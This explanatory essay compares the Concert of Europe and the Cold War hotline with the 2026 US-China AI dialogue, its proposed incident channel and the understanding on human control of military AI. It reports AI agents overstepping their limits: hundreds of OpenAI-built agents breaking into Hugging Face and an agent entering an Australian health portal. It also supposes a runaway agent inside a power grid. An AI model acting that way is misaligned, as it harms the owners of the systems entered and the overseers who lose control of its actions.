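The Belgians rebelled against the Dutch king in August 1830. France might have annexed the country, and the other powers might have fought to stop it. Ambassadors of all five powers met in London that November and soon agreed that Belgium should be independent and neutral. They also barred their own royal families from its throne, and the French king declined it on behalf of his son. When the Dutch invaded in August 1831, a French army marched in to help the Belgians. The intervention could have led to annexation, but the powers had already agreed what would count as one. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, privately warned that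 France would face a general war if its troops stayed, and they left within weeks.

The Concert failed in 1853, after Russia occupied Ottoman territory on the Danube. The other four powers drafted a compromise, which Russia accepted but the Ottomans wanted to amend. A leaked Russian document then showed that Russia understood the text to grant the claims the Ottomans were resisting. Learning how Russia interpreted the text made agreement harder, and Britain and France abandoned the compromise. They went to war with Russia in March 1854.

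### Whether the Concert kept the peace

Scholars disagree about how much credit the Concert deserves for the four decades without a great-power war. The historian Paul Schroeder, in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), argued that statesmen had learned from a generation of war to stop competing as they had before and to accept shared limits. Korina Kagan, in *The Myth of the European Concert* (1997), studied crises over the Ottoman Empire and found that self-interest explained the powers' behavior better than the Concert's rules did. Branislav Slantchev (2005) credited the territorial settlement of 1815, which gave enough powers a stake in defending it.

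Matthew Rendall's *Defensive Realism and the Concert of Europe* (2006) examines four crises between 1814 and 1840. He finds that the balance of power restrained Russia, Prussia and France, but that all three also restrained themselves. In 1829, for example, Russia passed up a chance to destroy the Ottoman Empire. This finding fits Belgium well, where Palmerston's threat gave France a reason to hold back and the conference let it do so honourably.

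Debt, exhaustion and fear of revolution also discouraged war after 1815, and Europe's great powers avoided war with one another for even longer after 1871, when they consulted less regularly. The length of the peace is therefore weak evidence of the Concert's effect, and the handling of individual crises is better evidence. Those crises also show that the Concert depended on goodwill. In July 1914 Britain proposed a conference of ambassadors. Germany, which had been nearly isolated at a conference on Morocco in 1906, refused, and nobody could make it attend.

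Another difficulty with managing AI this way is that the Concert dealt mainly with territory. A French army in Belgium was easy to see and could be withdrawn, but a conference could not make a government unlearn a better algorithm.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962 took about half a day to reach Kennedy. Khrushchev announced his final concession on Moscow radio, partly to save time. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. It was a pair of teleprinter lines, not the red telephone of popular image, and each side wrote in its own language. The link carried text because written messages gave leaders time to think and left less room for mistranslation.

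The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet crews nearby might have thought that the Americans were entering the war, so Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to help the ship.

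Leaders can also lie over a direct line. When President Carter used the hotline in 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, a claim Carter publicly called false. A direct line also helps only if the other side answers. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two defence ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008.

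### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The US and Chinese governments held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed it again in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations. Days later, Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

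China's statement refers to its talks with the United States as an AI dialogue, while the American name is "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The article also reports a White House promise that the dialogue would meet by November. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to future systems far beyond human ability.

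The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the talks for the United States. In a November speech in New York, he said the talks were meant to protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). The incident channel would let either side warn the other promptly. He also expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. Earlier he had suggested discussing how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep terrorists and other private groups from gaining cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

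It is unclear whether the November round of the China-US AI dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November and said officials were preparing it within the trade consultations. By early December, no news report appeared to confirm that the two sides had met.

Running the talks through trade officials helps because those officials already meet often, but it also exposes the talks to disputes over tariffs and minerals. The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Washington accuses Beijing of not supplying rare earths as promised, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where they are expected to discuss the truce.

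### What would count as an incident

Neither government has said publicly what would require a warning, who would send it or how much it would reveal. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

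Two incidents from 2026 show how much this choice matters. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI agent also got into a health data portal run by the Australian government. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. The Australian one would meet neither, because the target was outside China and the United States and nobody reported serious harm.

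A low threshold for warnings would produce many about accidents the other country could ignore, and officials might stop reading them closely, while a high threshold would leave early signs of trouble unreported. The 1971 nuclear agreement avoided much of this problem because an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon is rare and alarming by any definition.

Governments also cannot warn each other about incidents they do not know about. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so even a perfect hotline would not have helped before then. Triolo points out that both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home, and that the channel would need technical staff. He also thinks its survival would depend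 on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning might reveal which safeguard failed, and a rival could exploit that.

The hardest case would be a Chinese or American agent inside the other country's power grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered an attack would have strong reason to blame a runaway agent. To be believed, an innocent government might have to hand over the agent's records, help shut it down and let outsiders investigate. The two governments would need to agree on such steps before the first emergency, since they would have only hours to respond once it began.

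In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri also points out that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could lead to that discussion, though comparing methods is far from accepting common requirements.

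### Human control over military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the new American chip rule. In an interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes such an agreement. In Global Times's report, Xi called for human control without singling out military decisions.

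Bessent described the agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to launching a "major military operation". The first wording would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what "major" means or how anyone would check compliance.

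Rivals would find it very difficult to check whether humans are involved, because the evidence is inside command posts they may not enter. Human involvement can also mean very little, since an officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

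Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. The new understanding covers more weapons, but so far the only evidence for it is one official's account of a conversation.

### The summit of three

Later the same day, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for the first summit of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders. Their "Declaration toward Peace" repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, the declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but gave no date and did not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals.

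In *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, Lotz (2026) lists the declaration's other subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel production and the immunity of state officials from international courts. AI is not among them. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

The sentence about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. With New START gone, the three leaders' joint statement is still useful, but the 2022 statement did little to restrain Russian nuclear threats. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised that officials from the three countries would keep coordinating, which may be the more practical result. If they do, they will have the beginnings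 of a three-power forum, though it has no announced role in AI.

### Who belongs at the table

The United States and China disagree about whether AI needs global rules. In Shenzhen, Trump said that his government opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also called for care over the technology's "bad elements". China wants the UN to have a central role. In July it launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with representatives from 29 countries, according to Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026). Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that a journalist asked in September whether the narrow incident channel meant China was moving towards the American position. The foreign ministry's spokesman answered that China still saw the UN as the main channel but was also willing to talk to Washington.

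Both positions suit the governments that hold them, since common limits would cost the leader most and China has many partners in the UN.

One argument for starting talks with only the United States and China is that they have most of the technology. Hoje Macau cites Epoch AI's finding that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity installed worldwide between 2022 and June 2026 was in the United States and 10 percent was in China. Two governments can also settle details faster than 20, and fewer people learn the secrets. The 1963 hotline at first linked only the United States and the Soviet Union, and France and Britain later got their own links to Moscow.

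Chan thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident of the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told VOA that cooperation is complicated because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If they are right, a narrower gap could make talks harder, which would count against the view that parity produces restraint.

Other countries have good reasons to want a place in the talks. Australia was the victim in one of the two incidents above, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have required either government to warn it. Nobody can make the most advanced chips without companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, so an agreement to limit chips would need Dutch and Taiwanese help. India and the European Union have large markets and could host data centres that fall outside a bilateral agreement. Smaller states fear that the powers will decide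 matters for them, as the Concert did when it settled Belgium's future largely without consulting the Belgians. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, made a similar complaint about Shenzhen, comparing it to the 1945 Yalta conference.

*The New Concert of Powers* (2021), by Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan, proposes that the United States, China, the European Union, India, Japan and Russia consult continuously through a permanent staff, without votes or binding decisions. One forum would replace the 15 bilateral channels between them. But it would leave out Taiwan and the Gulf states, and Russia's war in Ukraine has since made it much harder for Europeans to trust such a forum.

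UN bodies can speak for far more people. Stephen Jackson, the UN's representative in China, warned in November that the other 191 member states could fall behind the two leaders. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and a shared assessment of the risks could help governments without their own experts. But the panel's remit excludes military uses, and neither leader is likely to show its most advanced models to a body that answers to 193 states. Still, on 25 November China and the Netherlands backed wider talks on military AI, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*.

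These tasks do not all need the same members. Two governments could run an emergency line, provided they agreed to warn any third country affected by an incident. Limits on chips would need to include the countries that make and host them. Risk assessments would benefit from the widest membership.

### What no channel watches

The incident channel covers accidents and attacks, the dialogue covers risks and testing methods, and the understanding on military AI covers who makes decisions. None of them monitors parity or any other measure of the balance of power in AI, or requires either government to disclose how many chips it has or how capable its unreleased models are.

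As a small step, the powers could copy the rules on missile tests and announce AI training runs above an agreed size before they begin. The largest runs take months, so the other side would have plenty of time to ask questions. It would learn little from an announcement about how good the model would be, which makes announcements less useful for measuring the balance of power but easier to accept.

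Washington has shown no interest in going further and using the talks to keep the two countries level. Bessent praised the agreement on human control, but said in the same interview that American AI companies had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.
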